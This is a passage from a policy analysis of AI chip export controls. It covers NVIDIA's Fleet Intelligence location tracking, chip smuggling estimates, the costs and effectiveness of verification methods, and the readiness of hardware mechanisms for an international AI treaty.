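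Official sales of the H20 never recovered. NVIDIA reported about $50 million of them in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April. Its finance chief said that large orders had not come because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China. American licensing also held back sales, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the backdoor accusation. Chinese demand for NVIDIA's chips also persisted. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that in late November 2026 American lawmakers wanted answers about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. Buyers who get chips despite export controls evidently do not regard the risk of a backdoor as decisive.

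The episode therefore supports the claim that proposals alone can give a government a reason, or a pretext, to turn against a foreign supplier. This is narrower than what NVIDIA and the Chinese regulator claimed. It is unknown how many customers would leave for security reasons without that government's encouragement.

### Why would one state trust its rival's chips?

An agreement on AI would make the H20 problem permanent. China and the United States would each have to accept evidence from the other's chips, and each would fear a hidden way to spy or cheat. American efforts to use location checks against Chinese buyers make this harder, because under an agreement the same technology would have to provide evidence that both sides accept as neutral.

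In the flexHEG proposal, Petrie and colleagues respond by taking control of the rules away from any single country. A chip would accept a new rule only if an agreed minimum number of states (a quorum) had signed it. If five states held keys and any four could approve a change, no state could impose a rule on its own, and a thief would have to steal four keys.

Four allies could still outvote the fifth member, so China would be unlikely to join such a group without a veto, and the United States would want one too. Either country could then block an urgent security fix. If chips stopped working without recent updates, either could also shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign updates, so the quorum would create two kill switches instead of one. A basic set of rules that could not be revoked would prevent this but would carry its own security risk.

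A quorum also has no control over the factory. Even with an open-source design, a rival's engineers would need to know that the chips they receive match it. They could cut open a random sample, and if a manufacturer had altered 1 percent of the chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. But the engineers would still have to recognise the alteration among billions of transistors, and opening a chip would destroy it. States might accept this risk for a mechanism that only reports and is backed by human inspectors, but they have much less reason to accept it for one that can disable their computers.

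### NVIDIA makes its own location tool compulsory

NVIDIA opposed built-in controls while developing software that can help track chips. In December 2025, it announced an "opt-in, customer-installed" service for monitoring the health of data-centre chips, and repeated that the chips themselves contained no tracking technology or kill switches. The service, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026. NVIDIA published the code of the program that customers install. The program can read a machine's condition but cannot change its settings.

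The service soon became less optional. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, the day before a series of congressional hearings began, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips.

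It is unclear how much the tool can prove about a chip's location. NVIDIA's technical introduction explains how the service confirms a chip's identity and firmware, but not how it establishes the chip's location. Operators can label groups of machines by site, but they choose the labels themselves, so a smuggler could enter a false one. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses signal delays, which would be harder to fake. The identity check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20.

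Some customers seem willing to accept a tracking requirement if they could not get chips otherwise. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would gladly install the tool if it helped get sales approved. He also worried that the wider compliance drive could slow business with honest buyers. This is only one reseller's view, so it is thin evidence about customers in general.

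Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg called the announcement a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls. The shift concerns consent. In its August 2025 statement, NVIDIA defended monitoring tools as optional and under the user's control, but foreign neoclouds no longer have that option. Fleet Intelligence is still software that customers know about, and it cannot disable a chip, so NVIDIA has not abandoned its objection to kill switches. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that the company had not said when the requirement would start, whether BIS would receive data outside audits, or what would happen to a provider that refused. If refusal means losing access to new chips, NVIDIA will have considerable power over those providers even without a hardware kill switch.

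## Would they work at scale, in time and at a reasonable cost?

Until late 2026, NVIDIA publicly maintained that there was little smuggling for location checks to detect. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons, Fortune reported. In October 2026, NVIDIA called the diversion that governments and journalists had found "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

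Huang changed his position on 3 December, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He still denied that NVIDIA had knowingly diverted chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that NVIDIA was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

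### How much smuggling is there?

By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, estimates that these chips together have as much computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

The estimate of chip smuggling is very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much has gone undetected. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. If half of all smuggling is hidden, the true total is twice the known amount, but if 90 percent is hidden, it is ten times the known amount.

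Even so, "a drop in the bucket" is hard to defend. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which attributed about 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to China. The comparison is rough because the two counts may not cover the same chips, but 450,000 would be large relative to 1.12 million whether it is part of that total or additional to it.

### Which ways of finding chips work best?

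CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and location pings met all four criteria.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rated several of the same methods and mostly agreed with CSET. They differed mainly on asking owners to send in chips at short notice, which Avellar and Grunewald rated highly but CSET did not consider secure enough.

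| Method | How it works | CSET's verdict | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit and check serial numbers | Meets all four criteria | High |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in selected chips | Not secure enough | High, if requests are random and at short notice |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Not secure enough | Medium |
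| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a record of the chips | Not secure enough | Not rated |
| Location pings | Landmark servers time the chip's signed replies | Meets all four criteria | High |
| Other geolocation | Satellite signals or network connections indicate the chip's position | Not secure enough | Not rated |

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning fails because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

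Physical inspections can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly shipped servers to China and set up non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The reply to a ping would have been harder to fake with a replica, which has no chip to sign it.

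The CSET team compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and calculating how many diverted chips each method could be expected to detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not outperform pings on this measure in any scenario. CSET also expects the advantage of pings to matter more as the number of chips grows.

Pings did at least as well in every scenario CSET simulated, so reversing the result would take an input outside the tested range. But the scenarios are calculations, not observations of smugglers, and running more of them would not reveal a mistaken assumption they all shared, for example about how often owners would extract keys. The result also concerns detections per dollar, not how many chips pings would find in total or how much smuggling they would deter. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the exact deterrent effect is unknowable.

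Overall, CSET concluded that location checks would give investigators useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, at "a feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warned that the checks' shortcomings limit their net value and have received too little attention. It recommended letting companies try different methods at first, after which BIS could mandate the best.

AI chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, so CSET recommends that one organisation keep track of where each chip should be through every change of owner. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence does not meet that standard, because NVIDIA both sells the chips and runs the service.

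### What would location checks cost?

Published cost estimates differ widely. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer later reported an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $7.5 million to $37.5 million over three years.

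The number of servers explains part of the gap. Ansari notes that the 2024 estimate assumed only "several dozen". But 40 servers at $25,000 each would still cost $1 million a year, so the earlier estimate must also have assumed much cheaper servers. Cheaper servers may be realistic. Transformer reports that a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chips used Google's existing cloud servers, which suggests a regulator could rent some of the network instead of building it. The regulator would then have to trust the cloud company's security as well as its own.

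The servers are cheap compared with the chips. If the system covered one million exported chips, even the highest estimate would come to $12.50 per chip per year.

Following up suspicious results could cost far more. Suppose smugglers have diverted 20,000 of those million chips, and the system flags all of them along with 5 percent of the legitimate ones. Investigators would then have 69,000 flagged chips to check, and 49,000 of them would be false alarms. They would have to visit the data centres, though one visit could clear thousands of chips because many would be in the same place.

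BIS doesn't have enough staff or money to do this. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, and they doubt that even that amount would be enough. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet.

### Is the technology ready for export controls?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's own representatives had reacted to technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

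Foster's account is weak evidence by itself. He is recalling private conversations that support his own bill, and he said NVIDIA never put anything in writing. NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account.

Other evidence also suggests that basic location checks are feasible. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the tracking technology was readily available and that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that NVIDIA would need only a firmware update, because the chips already have the necessary hardware. NVIDIA is now making foreign cloud companies use its own location tool, so its industry association can hardly argue that such checks are infeasible.

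A fairer criticism is that location verification is untested. NVIDIA can show that its tool runs on more than 100,000 chips, but no public trial has shown how well a full network of landmark servers would perform against smugglers trying to deceive it. Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the bill was not yet a viable solution. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups asked Congress for a review of technical feasibility before it legislated. CSET's proposed testing period would address much of that concern without abandoning location verification.

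The time required depends on whether the mechanism needs new hardware. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, and critics cited this when the first draft of the Chip Security Act allowed only 180 days. But Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that location checks using features already in the chips could take as little as six months. Later drafts allow a year, which looks like enough time for a basic system but probably not for a chip with new signing hardware.

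Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring a valid operating licence before an advanced chip could connect. Ansari's review rates hardware-enforced licensing as still needing research and development, so evidence that pings are feasible is of little use in predicting how soon licensing could work.

### What would a perfect location check miss?

Even a system that always knew where a participating chip was would leave large gaps in US export controls.

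**Chips already sold** are the most immediate gap. A firmware update can add location checks to chips in use, but a Chinese company with smuggled chips has no reason to install it. The checks would therefore mostly affect future smuggling, not the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers may already have delivered. A regulator could use sales records to ask the original buyers where their chips went, although a shell company that bought them may no longer exist.

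**Offline chips** cannot reply to timing checks. Smugglers often divert chips before installation, and Avellar and Grunewald say the checks offer little visibility during shipping and storage. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that legitimate data centres that stay offline could use on-site audits instead. However, those audits bring back the cost of sending inspectors.

**Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad** can pass every check, because they are where they are supposed to be. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) shows Senator Tim Scott citing reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, calls cloud access "a path of least resistance"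 for companies that cannot import chips. Better location checks could make this route more popular by making smuggling harder.

Martin reports that the Commerce Department has since issued rules on remote access, which NVIDIA said it would apply worldwide. Enforcing them depends on knowing who the customers are. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking who owns the companies that rent chips, and auditing how much computing power cloud providers supply to each customer.

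**Chips made in China** are outside the system, because American rules cannot make Huawei add a location check. Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its production of AI chips in 2026. Each improvement in Chinese chips also reduces what the United States gains by tracking its own.

These gaps limit how much location checks can slow Chinese AI development, but the checks could still help catch smugglers. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asian shipping routes. Better records would help on those routes whether or not chips could report their location. CNAS (2025) recommended requiring companies to notify BIS when they export, re-export or transfer ownership of controlled chips. Location checks also need such records, because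 a regulator has to know where a chip is supposed to be to tell whether it is in the wrong place.

### Are the mechanisms for a treaty ready?

Ansari's April 2026 review rates the readiness of 20 ways to govern AI computing on a four-point scale. Some mechanisms are features of chips, while others are laws, inspections or records. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototypes, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to implementation. The table shows some of the ratings.

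| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' usage records; coarse monitoring of power use; physical inspections |
| Near-term | Software location checks; chip registries; identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | On-chip counting of computation; cryptographic evidence of how someone trained a model; FlexHEG; hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Joint approval of training runs by several states; on-chip limits on linking chips |

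Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Location checks are nearly ready, but on-chip tools for establishing what chips are computing still require research. Ansari based these maturity ratings on published literature, not new engineering tests, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. NVIDIA's progress with location software since April suggests that a rating can become outdated quickly when a company has a reason to build something, but no company has yet had a comparable reason to build treaty verification tools.

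CNAS estimates that getting the mechanisms into new chips would take 18 months to four years of technical work. Ansari adds CNAS's estimate of a further four years for enough of those chips to come into use. On these estimates, work that began at the end of 2026 would have its full effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

During that time the mechanisms could become less useful. The United States and its allies can require features on nearly every advanced chip only while they control the supply chain. New training methods also need less communication between chips, which makes limits on linking them less effective. Ansari cites start-ups that had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. One project synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. A limit designed today might therefore not work in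 2032, although these models were much smaller than the leading ones and are not evidence that scattered chips can match a large data centre.

### What could inspectors and off-chip devices do instead?

Inspectors and external sensors could start work sooner because they do not depend on new chips. Sensors that measure a data centre's power use and network traffic could cover older chips that lack suitable security features. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this promising, but say that whether such sensors could cover every case is still an open question.

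External measurements give less detail than a trustworthy report from the chip. Power use can reveal that a building contains a large computer, but by itself it cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. It helps to add data on network traffic and how busy the chips are. Ansari cites software that used such data to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where operators cooperated. Researchers have not systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work.

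On-chip mechanisms would still be valuable because they could let the parties verify what a chip is doing, rather than shut down chips that inspectors cannot otherwise check. The parties could then let permitted work continue and rely less on inspectors, which may make an agreement easier to accept.

Neither approach works on a data centre that the inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding such sites the hardest part of enforcing an agreement. Satellites can usually spot a site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips, because it uses around 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container and looks like any other building with air conditioning.

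Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if owners tried to conceal them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

They caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But one of the treaty plans they reviewed would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and no known method could reliably find a secret site that small. Tracking every new chip from the factory would stop the number of hidden chips from growing, but it would not find chips hidden before tracking began. As developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips,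 those hidden chips could become enough to break an agreement.
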